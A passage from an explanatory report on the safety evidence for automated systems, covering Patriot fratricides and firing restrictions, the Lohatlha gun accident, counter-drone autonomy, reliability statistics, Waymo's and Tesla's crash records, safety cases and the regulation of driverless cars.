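Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of the Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that the interceptors should have searched only a limited area. He said the ones fired at both jets had made large course corrections to reach them. His explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the battery had tracked the actual Tornado and only mislabelled it.

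The F/A-18 would probably have survived if the interceptor had been designed to destroy itself when it found nothing near the predicted position. However, engineers can't make the search area very small, because predictions are never exact and a real missile could be outside it. The Dhahran battery missed its Scud because it searched a small area around a bad prediction.

### What the changes after 2003 achieved

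After the shootdowns, commanders barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Unencrypted IFF avoids the encryption that had performed badly, but an enemy can copy its answers more easily.

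Hawley reports that after the second shootdown the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. From then on, every shot needed the Air Force's specific approval. This removed the self-defence exception under which the Tornado had been shot down, so an isolated crew could no longer kill anyone by trusting a false label.

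It also made the Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles. Suppose a missile travels at 1,500 metres per second, the radar detects it 75 kilometres away, and the battery must destroy it at least 15 kilometres away. The battery then has 40 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second needs 15 seconds to travel 15 kilometres, and classifying the track might take another 10. That leaves 15 seconds to contact the Air Force, explain the situation and get an answer. In Hawley's view, the decision removed the Patriot from combat.

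No Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft in that campaign, but this is very weak evidence about the new rules, because no Patriot fired at all. Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles that a Patriot needed to stop, so the coalition never found out how much harm the restriction would have done. The two shootdowns killed three people, while the single Scud that got through at Dhahran killed 28. Few missiles are that deadly, but if the Air Force had imposed its rule from the first day, one comparable hit would have killed far more people than the rule saved.

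Leaving the batteries alone would also have done harm. Trench Art describes allied pilots who, when a Patriot radar locked on to them, dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the radar planes for help. The day after the Tornado was lost, an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery and destroyed its radar dish. The Air Force called this an accident, but another F-16 pilot was openly relieved that there was one fewer radar to target him. Allied pilots who fear a battery can therefore leave it unable to stop missiles, even if it never fires at a friendly aircraft.

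The Army later developed a new version of the software, PDB-6, to address many of the problems of 2003, but the restriction on firing remained in place. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorize any Patriot shot. Keeping this outside check on shots at aircraft was sensible, because crews were still making similar errors in tests. For ballistic missiles, a better compromise would be to approve shots in advance, for a limited time and only at tracks that a second sensor has confirmed. However, a battery cut off from other units would then have to hold fire.

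### The gun at Lohatlha

Limiting where a weapon can point can prevent some mistakes. Stops on a ship's gun keep it from hitting the ship's own mast, and stops on a firing range keep a gun from turning towards people. In combat, stops leave a blind sector, from which an enemy can attack if no other weapon covers it.

On 12 October 2007, eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, lined up 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line of guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

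Early accounts suggested a computer out of control. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the next day, described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly, emptied its magazine and sprayed hundreds of shells. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, far fewer than the newspaper described. That is doubtful too, since a gun of this type fires about nine rounds a second from each barrel and would need roughly two seconds to fire that many.

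The software explanation came mainly from Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence guns in the 1990s. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he couldn't believe the cause was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials and knock down the poles and rope meant to restrain it. He had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. His account is a good reason to investigate the software, but it concerns trials held about a decade earlier and does not show what moved the gun at Lohatlha.

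The army's board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and a lever that selects the hand-operated drive. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns turned out to have sheared pins. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police investigation also ruled out software and negligence.

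The mechanical explanation is much better supported, because the sheared pins are physical evidence and Young's account is not specific to this gun. It also fits Lekota's statement that the crew had set the gun to manual. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrel within preset boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped it in position, so the manual setting may have mattered because it left no computerised limits to stop the gun when it swung.

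After the board reported, Young still thought there had been negligence. He told Engelbrecht that his information suggested nobody had fitted end-stops, which would have halted the gun and disconnected its power. This claim is separate from his earlier one about software and is compatible with a broken pin. With a stop 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the shells would have passed about 35 metres in front of the next gun. Because the stop is a physical limit, it would have protected the soldiers whether the cause was a pin, a program or a careless technician.

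The army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a minister's reply published by People's Assembly. This was a safe state in peacetime, when the army lost only some training, but in a war it would have left whatever the guns were protecting without their defence.

### Automated weapons against drones

Ukraine can't fire a Patriot interceptor at every cheap long-range drone that attacks its cities in waves. Its forces also use machine guns and interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram a target or explode next to it. Developers are automating more of the work, partly because the attacking drones arrive in large numbers and partly because jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator.

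Makers often call these weapons autonomous, but the word covers very different designs. A gun turret may detect a drone, follow it and calculate where to aim, but wait for a person to fire. An interceptor may need a pilot for most of its flight and steer itself only over the last few hundred metres, once the pilot has chosen a target. Another weapon may do everything itself unless someone intervenes. A single product may offer all of these as settings.

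Much of the public information about such weapons comes from the companies that sell them and from videos of successful shots. A video can show that the aiming worked on that occasion, but not whether a person approved the target, how often the weapon missed, or how many birds and friendly drones it would have fired at without approval. Claims that a turret can defend a site alone should therefore be treated as unverified manufacturers' claims until someone independent has tested the turret with its approval step switched off and friendly aircraft nearby.

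The hardest design choice is what the weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator.

| Response to a lost link | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop firing or break off the attack | Shots that nobody can stop | An enemy can disable the weapon by jamming it |
| Finish attacking a target that a person has approved | Escape by jamming at the last moment | Nobody can correct a mistaken approval |
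| Keep choosing new targets | Loss of the defence under jamming | Friendly aircraft depend entirely on the classifier |

The second option makes the most sense for a small interceptor drone, because a person has already looked at the target and the period in which nobody can intervene is short. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour and chasing a drone flying at 185 closes the last 500 metres in about 16 seconds. The interceptor must also be unable to switch to another target if it loses the first, or it could repeat the F/A-18 accident on a smaller scale.

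A gun is harder to make fail-safe, because it may lose contact for hours and face many targets. A commander could approve firing into a sector of sky for a fixed period, perhaps ten minutes, during which no friendly aircraft should enter it. The gun would stop firing at the end of that period unless it had received a new approval. The sector must also exclude low angles over houses, because bullets that miss a drone could hit them. A pilot who returned early in a damaged jet would still be in danger, and an enemy could stop the gun by jamming the link until the approval expired.

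## How much evidence it takes to show that a system is safe

A system that has had no accidents may be very safe, or it may not have run long enough to have one. Telling these possibilities apart statistically takes a lot of exposure, measured in miles for a car and engagements for a weapon. Rarer accidents require more exposure.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *r* be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To show that a car fails less often than *r*, engineers look for the distance at which a car that was only as good as *r* would have just a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 makes *rn* equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is 3.0. The distance is therefore:

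*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

After that many miles without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *r*. This means that a car with a true rate of *r* or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, covers that distance in about 16 months.

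Any death raises the amount of evidence required. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, with two it becomes 6.30, and with three 7.75. Each of these is the average number of deaths at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing the observed number or fewer.

Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If its death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, it would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would need far fewer. By the factors above, after 580 million miles it would have about an 87% chance of having shown that it is safer.

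Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That is still true when safety is measured by deaths. Waymo is accumulating the miles needed only because it already carries passengers.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a stricter target, the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours that regulators often set for critical systems in airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

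The argument starts with an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *s*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only one chance in 1,001 of running for another million. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

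Better background knowledge helps less than engineers might hope. If a team's last 20 products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a 21 in 22 chance of meeting its target. The remaining chance of about 5% that it misses is far too high for a system that must almost never fail.

Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command-and-control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

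Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the argument but denied that it set one numerical limit for every system. What engineers can show depends on how much testing they can do and what they already know. For cars, injuries are common enough to measure. But showing that a system meets Mobileye's proposed target of one death per billion hours would take 75 billion miles without a death at 25 mph, or about 360 years of driving at Waymo's present pace.

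### Waymo's serious injuries

Waymo publishes miles and crash rates for five cities through June 2026. Its "serious injury or worse" category covers crashes in which anyone was seriously hurt or killed, whoever was at fault. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 55. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
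|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the benchmark drivers, they would have had 58 such crashes on average. The chance of having three or fewer would be e^(−58) × (1 + 58 + 58²/2 + 58³/6), or about 2 in a thousand billion billion. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, that chance would be only about one in a billion. A count of three has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right.

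The difference is therefore real unless something is wrong with the counts or the benchmark. The counts may be missing some cases, because Waymo takes the severity of an injury from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. But even with ten more cases, the comparison would be 13 crashes against 58, a reduction of 78%.

The results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, meaning it had none, but ordinary drivers would also have had none over the same distance about 15% of the time.

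### Three deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. By August 2026, its driverless cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, according to unofficial counts, and apparently nobody considered Waymo at fault in any of them.

When three events are observed, the upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, which over 271.3 million miles is 2.9 per 100 million. This figure includes deaths up to August but miles only up to June. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 35 million more miles by the end of August, which lowers the bound to 2.5. The US death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024 and, on early estimates, about 1.1 in 2025. Three fatal collisions would therefore not be surprising whether Waymo's cars were involved in deaths at twice the US rate or at a fifth of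 it.

Even with no fatal collisions in 271 million miles, the fleet would only have shown that its rate was below 1.1, roughly the national average. It has had three, so it would need to reach about 700 million miles without a fourth to show the same thing. At its present pace, that would take until about the middle of 2028.

The national rate is also a rough comparison. It includes deaths on all roads, including freeways and rural highways, where speeds are higher. A collision between two cars that kills one person counts as one death, although both drivers were in a fatal collision. A fair benchmark would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the same city streets. Leaving out collisions that were not Waymo's fault would reduce its count to zero, but the benchmark would then have to leave out blameless human drivers too.

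The count of deaths also fits poorly with the count of serious injuries. If all three fatal collisions were among the three crashes in the table, Waymo's cars would have had no serious crash that everyone survived. That is unlikely, since serious injuries normally far outnumber deaths. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report that in June 2026, in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. At least one of the fatal collisions is probably missing from the table because it happened after June or on a freeway, which Waymo's figures exclude, or because it still lacked a police report.

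### The peer-reviewed study

Waymo bases these comparisons on a method its researchers published in a scientific journal. The main study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million rider-only miles driven up to January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage comes from Waymo itself. For human drivers, the study uses police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates, restricted to the same places and types of vehicle and road. It sorts the crashes into 11 types so that an improvement in one type can't hide a worsening in another.

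The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused an injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle. No type of crash was significantly more frequent, although 56.7 million miles could easily be too few to detect a real increase in the rarest types.

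Three choices in the method affect the size of the benefit:

- **Counting vehicles.** If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's record covers only its own cars, so the researchers compare it with the rate per vehicle. Because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, using the rate per crash would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.
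- **Location.** Crashes are more common in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving. The researchers therefore give more weight to human crash rates in the areas its cars use most.
- **Under-reporting.** They assume that police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. On Waymo's current figures, removing this correction would cut the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags contain no such correction.

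Everyone who wrote the study had also worked on *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which lists a Waymo email address for every author. That earlier paper found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Peer reviewers can check a company's method, but they have to trust the mileage it reports. Waymo lets anyone download its data and identifies each crash by its federal report number, so outsiders can at least repeat the calculation.

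### What independent researchers found

For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

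The researchers had to make many judgements by hand. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left. But even if they had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its cars would still have had about a third fewer than human drivers. Their figures for human drivers also leave out the many crashes that drivers don't report, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it is.

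The city results varied much more. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures may be right, because IIHS's measure includes many crashes without injuries and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the city's riskier districts. Still, the gap shows how much the measured benefit depends on which crashes a study counts and which benchmark it uses.

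Quartz (2026) cites analysts who object that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. The benchmark allows for this by covering similar roads in the same places, but the result then applies only to those roads, and not to freeways or snow. Waymo also has not adjusted the result for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

Human drivers also tend to have older cars, whose safety features may be worse. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that addresses this. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with only drivers of recent cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Liability claims give some indication of fault, because people make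 them against a party they hold responsible. Waymo worked on the analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent.

Fault matters because other drivers cause many of the collisions. In August 2026, a human driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, and the driver was cited for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

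A car that brakes without good reason can contribute to a rear-end collision even if the police blame the driver behind. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars and ran into other vehicles 91% less often. Unexpected braking may still cause some crashes, but apparently not enough to cancel the benefit.

None of these rates includes delays to emergency vehicles. According to a copy of an article from The Verge, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

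### The child in Santa Monica

The collision in Santa Monica shows how hard it is to compare a machine with a human driver using a single event. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph and hit the child at about 6 mph, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

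The claim is plausible as a statement about reaction time. If a person and the computer both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the person would hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6 if they started braking about 0.3 seconds later. A person could easily be that much slower to react.

But in Waymo's comparison, the human driver is already travelling at 17 mph. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and that the SUV blocked the view. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. On the same assumptions, a person driving at 12 mph who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car would have stopped just short of the child.

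Therefore, even if Waymo's model of reactions is accurate, it doesn't show that the car drove as well as a careful person. Many human drivers would not have slowed to 12 mph, and some would have been looking at their phones. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school, which is a better question than how quickly it braked.

Waymo's cars have had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where its benchmark predicts 93, so overall they are much safer around pedestrians than the average driver. That record does not show how they compare with human drivers outside schools at the start of the day, when careful drivers slow down and children are most likely to run out.

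### Tesla's thinner record

Outsiders can't make the same calculations for Tesla. IIHS reports that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, and without mileage outsiders can't work out how often a company's cars crash. Tesla has also withheld the descriptions in many of its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information. Without those descriptions, researchers can't judge the crashes as the IIHS team judged Waymo's, or tell whether the robotaxi was moving into another vehicle's path or waiting at a light.

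Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD, but these describe the software and a human supervisor together. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may take over when the road becomes difficult. The figures may help someone decide whether to use FSD while supervising it carefully, but they are very weak evidence about the safety of a Cybercab with nobody to take over.

Under the zero-failure rule, Tesla would have to drive about 18 million driverless miles in Austin without a serious-injury crash to show that its cars were better than human drivers, because Waymo's human benchmark for such crashes there is 0.17 per million miles. A hundred cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week would need nearly three and a half years. Counting all injury crashes would provide evidence much sooner, because the Austin benchmark for those is 3.25 per million miles, and less than a million miles without one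 would be enough.

Researchers can learn a little without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. If a company's cars hit stationary objects in an unusually large share of their crashes, that suggests a weakness. But the mix doesn't show how often the cars crash, since a fleet could have the same mix as human drivers and crash ten times as often.

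Tesla cannot rely on Waymo's record either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed more often per mile than Waymo's did in the same city. Both companies ran Level 4 cars with lidar, and they were much more alike than Waymo and Tesla are.

### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group to measure. It also notes, correctly, that recent miles make up a growing share. It had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. But pooled results still describe an average of past versions, so they may not reflect the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers ride with.

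Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a change meant to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse the new fault might be. The main way to rule this out from experience is to run the changed software for a long time. Waymo's fleet has a very good record, but an update in August 2025 introduced a fault that led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

A large fleet can check a new version for some kinds of harm fairly quickly. At 4 million miles a week, a version in use for six weeks covers 24 million miles, which would result in 16 injury crashes at Waymo's past rate. If the update had doubled the risk, there would be about 32, which would be hard to miss, but an increase of a fifth would mean about 19, which could easily be chance. Six weeks without a death would show only that the death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than ten times the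 national average.

Miles driven before an update are still some evidence of safety after it, because most of the software and hardware stays the same, but deciding how much to discount them is hard. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs were. The problem is harder with a learned model, because retraining it can change its behaviour in situations that the engineers weren't trying to affect.

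A change of place has a similar effect. How reliable software is depends on its environment, and none of the five cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow. By August 2026, Waymo cars were also driving in Denver, which does. The record from the five cities is good evidence that the cars will handle Denver's intersections in dry weather, but almost no evidence that they can stop on ice.

### Two errors in eleven engagements

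There is far less evidence about weapons than about cars. The Patriot's two fratricides in eleven engagements in 2003 give an error rate of 18%, but with so few engagements the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. If the true rate were 2.3%, two or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 52%, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. The record is therefore consistent with a system that fires on friendly forces in one engagement out of 40 and with one that does so in half of them.

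Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the engagements as independent, although the batteries shared the same software and had similar training and rules. The rate also depends on how many friendly aircraft and missiles are in the air, so it would not apply to another war even if the Patriot had not changed.

The Patriot's nine apparent successes against ballistic missiles are just as hard to generalise from. A system that failed against 28% of missiles would still have a 5% chance of stopping all nine. Commanders who cite the nine successes and critics who cite the two fratricides are both relying on very small samples.

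An army would need about 300 engagements without hitting a friendly aircraft to show, by the zero-failure rule, that fewer than one in 100 engagements does so. Patriots have fired many more times since 2003, in Ukraine and the Middle East, but the armed forces that use them don't publish complete counts of engagements and errors. Those records would be valuable even if they stayed secret, as long as the people who set the rules for automatic fire could see all of them.

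### Simulation and exercises

Simulation can supply far more trials than real use, especially if engineers focus on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. If the software handles 30,000 simulated versions of this without a collision, the zero-failure rule gives a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 encounters, or less than one such collision per billion miles. Collecting the same evidence on the road would take 3 billion miles of driving.

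The result depends on how well the simulation matches the road. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the collision rate could be ten times higher. If the simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, the 30,000 successes may be very weak evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article makes a similar point, that cheap computing allows enormous numbers of tests but doesn't remove the doubt about whether the test equipment is right. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator hides a fatal flaw, running it for longer will not reduce that chance.

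Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, because drunk driving and speeding cause many deaths and the software does neither. But the reconstructions can't show how many new fatal crashes the software would cause, because they include only crashes that human drivers had.

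Unlike a simulation of the software alone, a military exercise also tests the crew and the radios. It can include many more friendly aircraft than an army would risk in combat. A few hundred realistic engagement decisions would be enough to show that the error rate under those conditions was below 1%. But the crew knows that nobody will die if they wait, planners may have loaded every IFF code correctly and briefed every pilot, and the opposing side may behave as the crew expects. A system could therefore do well in an exercise that left out the problems that caused the shootdowns of 2003.

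It takes much less evidence to show that a system is less safe than claimed. If a system errs in 1% of engagements, the chance that it will make at least three errors in 20 trials is about one in 1,000. An army that gets such a result should restrict the system or warn its crews without waiting for more data. The US Army had bad results from its Patriot tests before the 2003 war but did not pass them on to the crews.

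## How companies, regulators and armed forces decide that a system may be used

A company can't drive enough test miles before release to prove that its cars rarely kill anyone, and no army can fire enough missiles to measure how often its anti-aircraft batteries would hit friendly aircraft. The decision to use such a system usually rests instead on a written argument about safety, a set of legal requirements, or both.

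### A safety case for a robotaxi near a school

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers begin with a broad claim, such as that a robotaxi is safe near schools, and divide it into narrower claims until each one is small enough to test. They also look for defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail even if all the evidence were accurate. One small branch might look like this:

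| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When children are arriving at or leaving school, the car will not hit a child who steps out at least 5 metres ahead |
| Argument | The car keeps to 15 mph on those streets, and from that speed it can react and stop within 5 metres |
| Evidence | Track tests with child-sized dummies, and driving logs that show the car kept to 15 mph |
| Possible defeater | The car cannot brake as hard on a wet road |

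If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops from 15 mph in about 4.6 metres, so the argument works on a dry road. If rain reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 7 metres and the claim is false. The engineers could lower the limit to 12 mph in the wet, which cuts the stopping distance to 4.7 metres, but they would then need evidence that the car can tell when the road is wet.

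The margin is small even in good weather. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica before it braked, this car would need 5.6 metres to stop. The claim also does not cover a child who steps out 2 metres ahead, whom the car would hit at about 13 mph. The engineers would need to add another branch for that child, perhaps with a lower speed beside parked vehicles, or argue openly that the remaining risk is acceptable.

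A safety case is useful mainly because it exposes such gaps before the system is used. Its main weakness is that the company usually writes it, and people who want to release a product are poor at finding reasons not to. Reviewers from outside the project should therefore look for defeaters. They also have to repeat the review when the software changes, since an update like Waymo's in August 2025 can undermine a previously sound argument.

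### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a computer that crashes or a sensor that stops working. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Hazards with higher ratings require stricter design and testing. In a driverless car, engineers can't lower a rating by counting on a driver to keep control.

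ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by an inadequate design when nothing has broken, and by misuse that the designers could have foreseen. This is close to what partial competence means. Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then fix the known hazards and use simulation and road tests to search for others. Uber's system reported no sensor faults before the Tempe crash, so a company could have fully followed ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and still built software that kept discarding a pedestrian's tracking history.

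UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole safety case. Koopman, the safety engineer who has criticised Waymo over school buses, led the drafting. The standard lists topics the case must address, including faults, perception, maintenance, software updates and people outside the car, and it calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so two companies could follow it and still choose very different levels of risk.

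US federal law does not require companies to follow any of the three.

### Uber's safety management

Uber's test centre in Tempe had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. But the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible both for assessing those risks and for keeping the cars running. The division had a list of core values but no formal safety plan, and no document that set out who should assess which risks.

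Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that behaved like jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met such people on the road. Yet the software, built by another part of the company, could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

Even a simple safety case would probably have brought these facts together. Uber would have had to write down that the software might mispredict a jaywalker's movements, and that the operator would then have to brake. An obvious objection is that the operator might not be watching. Uber already had evidence of this, because it had retrained nine operators and dismissed nine others for breaking its phone policy. It rarely reviewed the video that could have revealed more violations, and it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Each safeguard relied on another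 that was missing or weak, and nobody was responsible for noticing this.

The NTSB assesses an organisation's safety management by looking at its policies, how it manages risks, how it checks that its safeguards work, and how it teaches staff about safety. It found failings at Uber in all four areas. For example, Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested the Tempe operator, even though her supervisor came to the scene after the crash. The investigators ruled out impairment as a factor in the crash, but the missing test shows that Uber applied its own rules loosely.

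After the crash, Uber commissioned an external review and changed its software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. This was an easy test, because the engineers knew which case they had to fix. More usefully, Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped delaying emergency braking, at least at its new top speed of 25 mph. That suggests Uber could have dropped the delay earlier by testing at lower speeds.

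The NTSB also blamed Arizona for weak oversight. It recommended that the state require a safety plan from each developer and have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It wanted NHTSA to evaluate developers' safety self-assessments and to make submitting them mandatory, since it was voluntary at the time.

### Correction after release

The United States does not approve car designs before sale. NHTSA sets standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and the agency checks afterwards. In most other countries, a new model needs approval first, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

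The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none tests how well software drives. A robotaxi could meet them all and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. NHTSA deals with bad driving mainly through investigations, recalls and crash reports, which it has required from makers of automated systems since 2021.

NHTSA usually acts only after somebody has been hurt or endangered. This lets companies release useful technology quickly, and a software recall can be fast, but Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the Senate in 2019 that this reactive approach was "misguided". NHTSA had declined to check whether manufacturers prevented drivers from using Level 2 systems on unsuitable roads. Sumwalt reported that Tesla had responded to the same concern by saying that such limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

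The agency also needs good data to correct problems after a system is in use. According to a June 2026 letter to the agency, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), there are "dangerous gaps" in the data the agency collects about automated vehicles, and Tesla has promoted FSD with misleading safety statistics.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* called on developers to fix driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency also summoned the developers to meetings. It could threaten to enforce the law against particular defects, but it had no standard that every car had to meet for dealing with emergency crews. It has begun work on national standards for driving competence and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

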